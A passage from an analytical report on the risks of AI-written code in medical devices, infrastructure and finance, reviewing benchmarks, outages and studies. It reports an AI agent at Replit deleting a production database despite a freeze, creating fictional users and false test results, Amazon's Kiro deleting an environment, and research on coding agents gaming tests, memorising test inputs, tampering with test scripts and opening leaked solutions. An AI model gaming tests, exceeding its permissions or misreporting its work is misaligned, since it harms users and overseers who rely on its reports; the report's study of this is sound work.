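Manufacturers maintain device software for years, and a change that works today can make the next one harder. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Sun Yat-sen University and Alibaba, was designed to measure this. It uses 100 pairs of versions from 68 Python projects. On average, 233 days and 71 saved changes by human developers separate the older version from the newer. AI agents started from the older version and had up to 20 rounds to pass the newer version's tests. In each round, one agent studied the failing tests and wrote up to five requirements, and another changed the code to meet them.

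If n(c) is the number of tests that code c passes, c₀ the starting version and c* the human developers' later version, the score for a round is

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c*) − n(c₀)) if n(c) ≥ n(c₀)

a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / n(c₀) otherwise.

Suppose the old version passes 80 tests and the human version passes 100. An agent whose code passes 90 scores 0.5, and one whose code passes only 60 scores −0.25. The final score averages the rounds and can give later ones more weight, so that early shortcuts lower the score more if they cause trouble later.

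Most of the 20 models completed fewer than half the tasks. Most also got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without a regression (a change that breaks a previously passing test), and only two, both Claude Opus models, got through more than half without one. Regressions became more frequent in later rounds for 12 of the 20 models, though for 11 each regression tended to break fewer tests. The regression figures are probably worse than they would be in everyday use, because the agent changing the code was not allowed to run the tests itself.

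Every company's models scored higher with each release, and the gains were largest among models released in 2026. The paper dates from March, so today's models may well score higher still. Researchers can test them on the published benchmark, which has grown to 226 tasks according to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026).

### Comparison with human programmers

None of these scores shows that models write worse code than people. Every SusVibes task is a feature that a human programmer got wrong the first time, so the original programmers necessarily score zero. Wu and colleagues also started from human mistakes. A fair comparison would give models and people the same tasks, not selected for human failure.

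In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared how well an agent could build on agent-written and human-written code. They removed working functions from real projects and had an agent write replacements, keeping only those that passed the existing tests. They then gave an agent a further task, such as fixing a bug, on top of either the agent's code or the human original. Apart from chance, any difference in success therefore came from who had written the functions.

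Agents did worse on agent-written code than on human-written code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 percentage points. When the two versions led to different outcomes, the human-written version led to the better one 64.3 percent of the time. The best predictors of failure were small changes in how the agent-written code validated input and handled errors. In a pump, this code determines what happens when a sensor returns invalid data. The four models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, are no longer the strongest, and the study did not test how well human programmers worked with agent-written code.

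Chen and colleagues used formulas to compare finished solutions. For 15 of the 20 models, the generated code scored better than the human code on surface style, such as naming and line length. Code from all 20 models scored worse than the human code on a maintainability index that accounts for code complexity. This is weak evidence that the generated code is harder to maintain, because Patel and colleagues found that measures of this sort mostly failed to predict where agents would get stuck.

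In the New Relic survey, generated code had nearly twice as many critical problems in operation as human code. However, colleagues had reviewed the human code, while most of the teams often shipped generated code without checking it line by line. The missing review may explain some of the gap, perhaps most of it. Patel and colleagues' experiment is better evidence, and it suggests that generated code is modestly worse, with the difference varying by model and task.

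### A falling rate and a rising number

Even if generated code becomes safer line by line, the total number of defects can grow. If V is the amount of new code and d the number of defects per line, the number of new defects is

N = V × d.

The number of defects can rise even when the defect rate falls. If a team writes 10,000 lines a month with 5 defects per 1,000 lines, it produces 50 defects. If it then adopts coding agents and writes 40,000 lines with 2 defects per 1,000, it produces 80. To stay at 50, it would need a rate of 1.25 per 1,000. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code in 2026 as in 2024, so the defect rate would have to fall to an eighth to keep the number of defects per engineer level, whereas the failure rate Veracode measured changed by one percentage point in a year.

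The SusVibes scores show the same effect less obviously. From Claude 4 Sonnet to Fable 5.1, the share of working programs that were insecure fell from 79 to 58 percent, but the number of working, insecure programs per 100 requests rose from about 45 to 50. The older model often failed to produce anything usable. Programs that visibly don't work seldom go into service, so as models become more capable, more of their insecure programs are good enough to ship.

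A lower defect rate in generated code helps less if a device's software grows. A pump needs only one stop routine, so if a better model writes that routine, the patient gets the full benefit of the lower rate. The benefit shrinks if the manufacturer uses the time saved to add a wireless link, a phone app and remote dosing, each of which can fail in its own ways.

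## What has gone wrong in infrastructure, medicine and finance

Benchmarks measure defects in code that nobody depends on, so finding out whether generated code has hurt anyone requires looking at failures of systems in use. The first difficulty is establishing whether a model wrote the code that failed.

### Establishing what a model did

When an infusion pump overdoses a patient, investigators can usually recover the version of the software it ran and the name of the engineer who approved each change, but they often can't tell who or what wrote the code. Some coding agents list themselves as co-author when they save a change, but a developer can switch that off, paste generated text under their own name, or rewrite half of a model's function before saving it. Where a company bans coding assistants, developers who use them anyway have a reason to hide it.

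Reports of failures "caused by AI" also mix several kinds of event. The pump may contain a faulty line of code that a model wrote. An agent with access to the live system may delete the dosing records, even if no program is faulty. An engineer may follow a model's wrong advice and make the change by hand. Or people may blame AI only because the manufacturer had recently announced that it was using AI. Only the faulty line is strictly a failure of generated code, and it is the hardest of these to prove from outside the company.

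### Three large outages with no known AI cause

In October 2025 Amazon's cloud-computing arm, AWS, had a 15-hour outage that took ChatGPT and other customers' services offline. In its published summary, Amazon traced the outage to a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which tasks happen to run. Two copies of a program were maintaining the internet addresses of DynamoDB, an AWS database. One copy had fallen behind and overwrote a newer address plan with an old one. The other then deleted the old plan, which left the database without an address. Human-written code in the Therac-25 had the same kind of fault. Amazon did not attribute the outage to AI. It also did not say who wrote the code, but companies seldom do in such summaries.

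On 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online, failed along with Teams and other products. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* reports that Britain's National Health Service was without email and Teams all day. Microsoft said on 13 November that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents" and blamed an earlier upgrade to its network.

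Within days, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna traced the failure to a bug in a gateway server fix that had begun rolling out in July. The bug made tasks queue for a shared resource, and under certain loads the queue stopped the server. Load tests missed it because the test labs concentrated on machines with fewer processor cores, and the bug was worse on machines with more. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the bug: reduced capacity, Teams traffic that had moved to the same gateways, and the North American peak. Without the bug, the servers would have handled all three.

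The denial came before Microsoft had publicly named the July bug. It most naturally means that no agent was acting on the network, and it doesn't clearly settle whether a model helped write the July fix. The outage therefore belongs among the failures that nobody has attributed to generated code, though that doesn't establish that people wrote every line.

The day after Microsoft's servers failed, the FAA halted all departures in the United States for about four hours. The agency had recently begun to introduce SMART, an AI-enhanced tool for managing air traffic, and some people immediately suspected it. Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026) reported that evening in *Old tech blamed for the ground stop that caused flight chaos* that SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, denied any connection.

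Explaining the ground stop to a House subcommittee, the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the main fibre-optic line was faulty. According to Bedford, the technician forced the installation through, and a flood of messages spread over a backup copper line (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). L3Harris blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, considered the router sound and called the failure "our vendor's error". He has asked the department's inspector general to investigate (MeriTalk, *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop*).

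Bedford's account is preliminary, but neither he nor Duffy nor L3Harris blamed AI. The parties knew the site, the device and the technician, yet almost three weeks later they still disagreed about what had gone wrong. Attributing a failure to generated code would be much harder, because an outsider who suspects a model usually starts with much less information.

### From a fault to a stopped service

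The effects of a faulty line of code spread the same way whether a person or an AI wrote it, so these outages also indicate what a generated one could do in the same place.

In the ground stop, older equipment became unstable under about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* reports that the disruption affected 17 of the country's 22 regional control centres and contributed to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days. About 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked. For aircraft that had not taken off, staying on the ground was a safe state, although passengers were delayed and airlines lost money. A hospital can't keep its patients waiting in the same way until the network recovers.

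Microsoft's gateways had no such resting state. As servers failed, the traffic system sent their users to the remaining ones, which then failed under the added load. More than 80 percent were unresponsive in less than two hours. Automatic rerouting normally protects a service from the loss of a machine, but here it spread the fault. Recovery was slow, partly because waiting traffic overwhelmed each restored server. The bug had also been hidden for months, so engineers could not simply switch back to the previous version, as they might have if it had caused a failure on the first day. They had to build a new update that returned the code to its earlier state.

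### Amazon's disputed outages

Amazon's incidents are the best-known cases in which reporters linked outages to AI tools. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had interrupted an AWS system for 13 hours the previous December. Engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and it decided to "delete and recreate the environment", according to The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages*. In the Financial Times article, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, employees said the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people operating them. The engineers involved did not need the second person's approval that is normally required. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI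 tools*.

Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions). The disruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one of 39 regions, and the company received no customer inquiries about it. Amazon argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand, but it has made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

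The two accounts conflict less than they appear to. An agent can delete an environment only if it chooses to and has permission. The newspaper's sources stressed the agent's choice, while Amazon stressed its permissions. Amazon is right that tighter permissions would have prevented the outage whatever the agent chose. But a permission that is safe for an engineer who would never use it to delete an environment may be unsafe once an agent inherits it.

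Employees told the Financial Times of at least two outages, but Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". Amazon had earlier told the newspaper that the second incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Both of Amazon's statements can be true if something failed that customers never saw.

The account changed again when it entered the OECD's public database. According to the AI-generated summary in *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026), Kiro made "unauthorized changes" and caused at least two outages. The newspaper had reported that engineers allowed the tool to make the changes. The summary does mention that Amazon blamed user error, but anyone who counts AI incidents from such entries will count a disputed event as an established one.

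A second dispute followed in March, about Amazon's shop. The website and app went down for nearly six hours, and customers could not complete purchases or see prices. Amazon blamed an erroneous "software code deployment". The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* quotes a briefing note for a staff meeting that listed "novel GenAI usage" without fully established safeguards among the factors contributing to recent incidents. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, adds that four high-severity incidents had occurred in one week. An early version of the document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

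Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon described the cause as unrelated to AI, saying that its systems had let one team's mistake spread too far.

Nobody outside Amazon can check this against the company's change records. The sentence may have been deleted from the draft because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong. Amazon knows more than the newspaper does, but it also sells AI coding tools and has urged its own engineers to use them. The draft and the denial could both be true. If an engineer asks an agent how to configure a service and then types the command, AI assisted the change but wrote none of its code. On the public evidence, one Amazon incident involved an action by an agent and the other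 involved bad advice, and neither is an established case of defective generated code. The wiki incident also shows that a model given outdated documents can mislead even an engineer who writes every line.

### Replit's deleted database

An AI agent's role was clearer in a July 2025 incident at Replit, a company that lets people build software by describing it. The user was Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. *Rethinking Autonomy* (Navneet and Chandra, 2025) summarises reports that the agent deleted a live production database although Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes. The agent also reportedly created 4,000 fictional users and produced false test results. Lemkin had repeated instructions in capital letters, to no effect.

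Navneet and Chandra partly blame the set-up. The agent worked directly on the live system, had more permissions than its task required, and could run destructive commands without anyone's approval. The freeze was only an instruction in the prompt, which could make a destructive command less likely but, unlike removing the permission, could not prevent it.

The agent later generated a statement that it had "panicked". Navneet and Chandra warn that such phrases can lead people to trust a system as they would a person. The statement is also poor evidence of what caused the failure, because it is generated text, like the false test results. Lemkin later reported that the data could be restored, although the agent's output had stated that it could not, so the harm was mostly reversible. If he had relied on that output and built a new database over the old one, the harm might not have been reversible.

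### Generated code for cars and factories

Evidence about code that moves physical equipment comes mainly from experiments. In *Generating Automotive Code*, Kirchner and Knoll (2025) had Qwen2.5-Coder-7B write adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The model is small enough for a carmaker to run on its own computers without sending confidential designs elsewhere. The code took the car's motion and its distance from the vehicle ahead as inputs and returned throttle and brake commands.

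Each version had to pass a check that the function was in the right place, then compile, then satisfy an analysis tool that included MISRA rules, and finally pass unit tests, which check a piece of code on its own. When a version failed, the model tried again with feedback, but Kirchner and Knoll withheld the details of failed unit tests so that the model could not tailor its code to them. The model averaged 16.3 attempts across three runs. Structure and compilation took about two each, the analysis tool 4.3 and the unit tests eight, so getting the code to behave correctly was harder than getting it to compile or satisfy the analysis tool.

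The three resulting programs then drove a simulated car behind another whose behaviour varied at random. All three kept a distance of about ten metres, mostly between eight and twelve, and none braked harder than the limit of

|a| < 5 m/s²

where a is the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. This is a respectable result for a small model, although three programs in a simulator can't establish how often the method would fail on a road.

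The limit itself deserves a closer look. Kirchner and Knoll's requirement applied only when the car was not braking in an emergency, yet they report as a success that the programs stayed within it even then. A car travelling at speed v that brakes steadily at a needs a distance of

d = v² / 2a

to stop. From 20 m/s, or 72 km/h, that is 40 metres at 5 m/s². Many cars can brake at about 8 m/s² on a dry road, which would take 25 metres. In an emergency, obeying the limit could cost the driver 15 metres. Whether that is a hazard depends on whether the car has a separate emergency brake that can override the cruise control.

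The ten-metre gap raises a similar question. The standard that Kirchner and Knoll used, ISO 15622, requires a clearance of at least

max(c_min, τ_min × v)

where c_min is a fixed minimum distance and τ_min a minimum time gap. If τ_min is 0.8 seconds, ten metres is enough only up to 12.5 m/s, or 45 km/h, and at 108 km/h the car needs 24. Kirchner and Knoll chose ten metres as a compromise between safety and comfort. A program that held that distance at every speed would follow their choice and violate the standard. The departure would then lie in the specification, and more attempts by the model would not correct it.

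On a real road, the defect could quickly cause an injury. At 20 m/s a car covers ten metres in half a second, less time than most drivers need to react, so a supervising driver offers little protection at that distance. An independent braking system with its own sensor offers more, provided that its design does not rest on the same misreading of the requirements as the defective system.

A programmable logic controller is a rugged industrial computer that operates valves, pumps and conveyor belts. In *LLM4PLC* (2024), Fakih, Dharmaji, Moghaddas and colleagues had language models write programs for these controllers, then ran the programs through a syntax checker, a compiler and a tool that checks whether a program can ever violate a stated property. The models used any errors to revise the code. Together with extra training, this procedure raised the rate of successful generation from 47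 to 72 percent, and experts' average rating of the code rose from 2.25 to 7.75 out of 10.

More than a quarter of the attempts still failed, with models that are now old. But a program that doesn't compile never reaches the plant, so it is less worrying than one that passes every check and leaves a tank's inlet valve open because nobody stated that the tank must not overflow. The level then rises for minutes. If a float switch wired directly to the pump cuts the power when the tank is full, the factory loses some production. But the tank overflows if the manufacturer has replaced that switch with another routine on the same controller, as the maker of the Therac-25 relied on software for protection.

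### Medicine and the clinician in the loop

A pump acts on the patient directly, but much other medical software only displays a number for a clinician to interpret and act on. Having a clinician involved delays harm, but clinicians are far better at catching some errors than others.

A common formula for estimating how well the kidneys clear drugs from the blood is

CrCl = (140 − age) × weight / (72 × creatinine)

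with the result multiplied by 0.85 for women. Creatinine is a waste product that doctors measure in the blood. For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kilograms and has a creatinine of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, the correct result is about 28 millilitres per minute. Suppose a model writes a calculator that expects these units, and the hospital's laboratory reports creatinine in micromoles per litre. The screen shows 0.3, and any doctor will see that something is wrong. Now suppose that the code has the right units but omits the factor for women. The screen shows 33, which looks perfectly ordinary. If the hospital halves the dose of a drug below 30, the patient gets twice the dose she should.

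So the clinician is good at catching absurd results but often misses plausible errors, which may affect every woman whose kidneys work at about that level. A pharmacist would catch such an error by recalculating the figure independently, but not by using the same calculator.

In *AgentMD* (2024), Jin, Wang, Yang and colleagues used a language model to turn medical articles into more than 2,000 clinical calculators, each a short program with documentation. Manual evaluation found an accuracy of over 80 percent on three measures of quality. That was a good result for an automatic procedure in 2024, but up to a fifth of the calculators may be wrong, so a hospital would have to check each one before using it. Newer models would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could be harder to find, since a doctor who has seen fifty correct results has less reason to question the next.

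A mistake of this kind lasted several years in code that had nothing to do with language models. In 2016 Britain's medicines regulator warned that a calculator in SystmOne, a widely used patient-records program, had given some people wrong estimates of their risk of heart disease. Doctors use the estimate to decide whether to offer a patient statins, which lower cholesterol. A patient who wrongly went without them might have a heart attack years later, and nobody could tell from that case alone whether the software had contributed.

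The same difficulty would hide injuries caused by generated code. An injury report typically describes what the device did and what happened to the patient, and the person who files it rarely knows whether a person or a model wrote the software. The manufacturer may not know either. Patients who receive the wrong dose are often already ill, so their doctors can attribute the harm to the illness. New device software also takes years to reach hospitals, so the code models write today has had little time to harm patients.

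A small calculation shows how little an absence of reports would prove. If a program runs n times without an injury, and the runs are independent, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n. That assumes that somebody would notice every injury. If people trace only a fraction r of injuries back to the code, the limit becomes

3 / (r × n).

If a million uses produced no traced injuries, and every injury would have been traced, the injury rate would be below 3 in a million. If people traced only one injury in a thousand, the same record would be compatible with a rate of 3 in a thousand. For generated code in medicine, nobody has published a reliable figure for the number of uses or the share of injuries traced, so the absence of traced injuries is weak evidence of safety and no evidence of hidden injuries.

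Medical software can cause harm without having a defect in the usual sense, for example by ranking patients for treatment using a criterion that disadvantages one group. A clinician who sees one patient at a time is especially unlikely to notice this.

### Finance, and 45 minutes at Knight Capital

Financial software can do its damage before anyone understands the first warning. The standard example is Knight Capital, an American trading firm. People wrote its code a decade before coding agents existed. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, reconstructed the case in an October 2013 order.

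Knight used a program called a router to split customers' large orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg was supposed to stop sending small orders once they had filled the large one. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg could not detect when the large order had been filled, but the fault had no effect because nobody used the function.

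In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to start. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers, and no second technician checked the work.

When the market opened on 1 August 2012, orders carrying the flag reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, while the eighth ran Power Peg and kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks, totalling over 397 million shares. Before the opening, an internal system had sent 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff did not act on them. During the emergency, staff made matters worse by removing the new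 code from the seven working servers, which caused incoming orders to activate Power Peg on those as well.

Knight lost more than 460 million dollars, or roughly

460,000,000 / (45 × 60) ≈ 170,000 dollars per second.

Knight would have lost about $10 million in the minute it might take a person to read an email and decide to stop the router. At that speed, human supervision can limit a loss but can hardly prevent it. An automatic limit could have prevented most of the loss by blocking orders once the firm's total position passed a fixed size. The SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls of this kind, and the firm paid a $12 million penalty.

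The order also shows why it is hard to attribute the loss to a single cause. Someone who saw only the faulty function would blame its author, but the function was harmless for years. The loss resulted from the combination of the move in 2005, the reused flag, the missed server and the ignored emails. If an AI agent had made any one of those changes, news reports would probably have blamed AI for the whole loss.

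### The Moonwell loss

A similar argument broke out in February 2026 over Moonwell, a lending service run by programs on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). Borrowers deposit one cryptocurrency as security and borrow another. If the security falls too far in value, anyone may repay part of the loan and take the security at a discount. The programs therefore need a price for every currency, which they get from a component called an oracle.

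One of these currencies was cbETH, a token that represents a holding of ether and was worth about 1.12 ether. To get its price in dollars, the code had to multiply two numbers:

price of cbETH in dollars = (cbETH in ether) × (ether in dollars)

A change to the oracle left out the second factor, so the service valued a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Well-secured loans then appeared to have almost no collateral, and automated traders repaid about a dollar of debt for each token they collected. Moonwell was left with about $1.78 million of debt not covered by collateral.

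Nobody disputes that the multiplication was missing, but people disagree about who is responsible. The security auditor Krum Pashov pointed out that the code's public record listed Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author of some of the changes, and many then blamed the loss on a model's code. The co-author label establishes only that the model took part, not which person or program first wrote the faulty line or what the developer had asked for. Pashov thought that an experienced human developer could have made the same mistake, and he stressed that the code hadn't been checked thoroughly enough. The team pointed to its tests and an outside audit, neither of which had stopped the change.

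Of the incidents here, Moonwell comes closest to a documented loss from generated code. It fits the definition of an error because a price of 1.12 dollars served nobody responsible for the system. It would also have been easy to detect. A test that compared the new price with the market, or a rule that rejected any price that fell by 99 percent in one step, would have stopped it, and neither check requires knowing who wrote the code.

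The loss was final because a completed transfer on a blockchain normally stands, and no operator can reverse it. A bank that finds a wrong price can often freeze payments that have not settled and reverse some that have. Even at Knight, the exchange cancelled the trades in six stocks, though the firm had to bear the losses on the rest. Moonwell's managers could quickly restrict further borrowing against cbETH, but correcting the oracle required a vote that took days, and the automated traders needed only moments. Other financial software does harm slowly. The British Post Office's Horizon system showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the irreversible step in that case was a criminal conviction.

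## Code that passes its tests without doing its job

Moonwell's tests failed to catch a missing multiplication, but there is no evidence that anyone had written the code to fit the tests. In test gaming, the form of reward hacking introduced earlier, a coding agent does write code to fit the tests, so passing them is weaker evidence that the code works.

### How shortcuts get rewarded

A test suite checks only a sample of the situations a program could face. The infusion pump must deliver no more than 10 units in any hour, whatever sequence of requests it receives, and the suite tries perhaps thirty sequences. If a programmer writes the code with that rule in mind, it will usually pass all thirty tests, so passing is good evidence that the code follows the rule. Passing is weaker evidence when programs are selected because they pass.

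Training is one such process. Developers give a model coding tasks, run tests on its answers, and adjust the model to make whatever it did in successful attempts more likely. The adjustment is the same whether the model repaired the fault or copied an answer. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, argues that tests only approximate what people want and that training widens the difference, because the model learns to exploit it. In the team's training data, attempts that retrieved an existing solution passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent overall. Only 4 percent of attempts did this, but training favours whatever passes more often. Attempts that tampered with the testing software passed 41 percent of the time, perhaps because the model mostly tried tampering when it was already stuck. Xiaomi's developers also noticed a tendency towards reward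 hacking in early experiments with their model, according to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026).

Selection for high test scores can also happen without training. Many agents work inside a loop that produces several versions of a program and keeps the one with the best test score. Zhao and colleagues describe a run in which the task was to build a C compiler. An early version was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the tests the agent could see and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Another version was a table of memorised test inputs, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The loop kept the table because it compared only visible scores.

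### The gap between visible and held-out tests

The compiler was one of 30 tasks in SpecBench, the benchmark that Zhao and colleagues published in May 2026. The smallest is a parser for a common data format, with a reference solution of about 1,500 lines, and the largest an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each task has a written specification, an average of 59 visible tests of single features and about 93 held-out tests that combine them. The specification already requires every combination, and a reference solution passes both sets. The reward hacking gap is

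Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

The memorised compiler has a Δ of 97 points and the genuine one a Δ of 10.

Nearly every agent scored close to perfect on the visible tests, whatever the model, so differences appeared only in the held-out tests. Stronger models had narrower gaps between the two scores, while larger programs tended to have wider ones. The 90th percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (28 in the paper's abstract). Taken literally, that would add about 50 points between the smallest task and the largest. But the fit is weak, with size accounting for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some short programs have features that interact in difficult ways, and some long ones consist of largely independent parts. An engineer can reasonably expect more trouble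 in a bigger program but can't predict the size of the gap from the program's length alone.

Giving the agents more attempts did not reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases became worse.

### Whether a gap proves gaming

The gap also includes programs whose features work separately but fail together. Zhao and colleagues inspected the generated programs and found this far more often than deliberate exploits, which were rare. In one database, the code for joining tables and the code for grouping rows each passed its own tests, but the grouping code could not find columns that a join had added. The program passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this failure deliberate.

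Ordinary imperfection is enough to produce a gap. Suppose each feature of an honestly written program works in 95 percent of its uses, independently of the others. A test of one feature passes 95 percent of the time, while a test that combines five passes

0.95⁵ ≈ 77 percent

of the time. Δ is then 18 points, and nobody has gamed anything.

An unusual case in the same paper supports this reading. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under human supervision, using a different and much larger test suite. The compiler passed 97.8 percent of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3 percent of the held-out ones. Its developers had not tuned it to the visible tests, so gaming them is an unlikely explanation for the Δ of 14.5 points. Almost all of the shortfall came from the compiler accepting invalid programs it should have rejected, a failure the larger suite had never tested for. Zhao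 and colleagues count this as reward hacking too, which stretches the term to cover any omission in a test suite.

A third set of tests would help to separate the two explanations. These would check single features, as the visible tests do, but with new inputs. The gap then splits into two parts:

Δ = (visible − fresh) + (fresh − held-out).

The first part is large if the code depends on the particular tests the agent saw. The memorised compiler would lose its 97 points here, since it fails on any new input. The second part is large if the features don't work together, and the database would probably lose most of its 65 points here. Another check is to change a visible test without changing the specification and ask the agent to start again. The new code should be much the same as the old unless the agent wrote it to fit the tests.

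Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, checked an agent's code with held-out tests that the agent had not seen. They gave the agent 154 hard programming contest problems in a folder with the tests and the scoring script, both of which it could edit. They had removed a random 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also looked for edits to the test files and had language models judge the finished code, and people reviewed whatever these methods flagged.

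Across three commercial agents from 2025, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. Human reviewers classified seven as reward hacking and three as heuristics, meaning rough methods that happened to work on the tests. The other four were genuine attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. In three other cases, a heuristic also passed the hidden tests because they were no more varied than the visible ones. Even the results of fresh tests are therefore not enough to judge the code, though they give an engineer a reason to read it.

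Explicit reward hacking was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests, at about 2 percent for Claude Code and under 1 percent for Codex and Gemini CLI. The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected some correct answers. On those, Claude Code wrote known answers into the code in three cases, Codex in four and Gemini CLI in two. Nine problems is a very small sample, but the contrast suggests that agents cheat mostly when an honest solution would fail the tests.

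### Current models

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) reran this benchmark in August with four current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. None cheated on more than 2 percent of tasks. The same four cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks from a second benchmark, which *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) built by altering tests so that they contradicted the specification. Any program that passes such a test must violate the specification or interfere with the test.

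The first number describes tasks that a capable model can usually solve, and the second describes tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, so neither is a general cheating rate for these models. Gabor and colleagues object that some of the behaviour in the second benchmark is arguably desirable, since correcting a wrong test is useful. However, the instructions forbade correcting tests, and an agent that adds a special case to the program leaves the wrong test uncorrected.

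Roth and colleagues also ran their own test on 89 realistic tasks. They left a folder with the solution and the tests where the agent could find it, as if someone had forgotten to remove it. Software recorded whether the agent opened the files. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent opened them with no instruction about shortcuts, with a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, and with a ban on reading that folder.

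| Model | No instruction | General warning | Explicit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |

Each figure rests on fewer than 90 runs, so differences of ten points may be chance. The behavior counted in the first column is easier to excuse than that in the second. A notice in the folder, as printed in the paper, explained what the files were for but did not forbid opening them. In one run, Opus 5 disclosed in its final report that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, yet that run counts the same as one in which an agent silently copies the solution.

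METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found so much cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol that it could not measure the model's ability. It usually estimates how long a task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, a model can complete half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR regards none of these estimates as robust. It detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, though it gives no percentage and notes that the wording of tasks can affect the rate. According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its documentation for the model.

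*Shortcutting the Fix* (Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) looks at agents that search for a finished answer. It tested three open models on repair tasks from public projects, where the real fix is often online. With ordinary instructions, the agents tried some shortcut in 55.5 to 91.0 percent of runs, as judged by a panel of language models. The panel's verdicts on whether an agent had tried a shortcut agreed with human reviewers 88 percent of the time. On one of the study's two benchmarks, the model with the highest rate solved the task with the help of a shortcut in 72 percent of its runs.

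*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) gave nine models three attempts each at 20 tasks from large open-source projects such as the Linux kernel. Gui first removed the answers by deleting later versions from each project's history and blocking the network. Nearly all the models still searched for them, first in the history and then across the rest of the machine, mostly on the harder tasks. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, whose only flagged behaviour came on a task where Gui considers such searching ordinary engineering. The study counts only attempts to find the answers, since there were none to recover, and Gui could not test the GPT models.

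Gui interprets the searching as a habit learned in training environments that leaked their answers. The Qwen Team's pass rates make that plausible, but Gui observed finished models and did not compare ways of training them. Some of the searching may also be innocent, since a sensible engineer repairing an old copy of the Linux kernel would check whether somebody had already fixed the fault. Ludwig and colleagues' ordinary instructions neither allowed nor forbade this, so their highest rates partly reflect agents breaking a rule they had not been given.

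For a pump, the kind of shortcut an agent takes matters more than the total number of shortcuts. A fix copied from a public project usually works, and a manufacturer's private dosing code has no published fix to copy. The shortcut to worry about is writing code that treats the tested cases differently from the rest, which an agent can do wherever it can see the tests.

### A safety requirement behind a fixed suite

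Suppose a manufacturer checks the pump's 10-unit limit with a suite that never changes, and the agent can run it as often as it likes. Let c be the share of finished programs that really keep to the limit, and w the chance that a program which doesn't will pass anyway. If correct programs always pass, the share of passing programs that are correct is

c / (c + (1 − c) × w).

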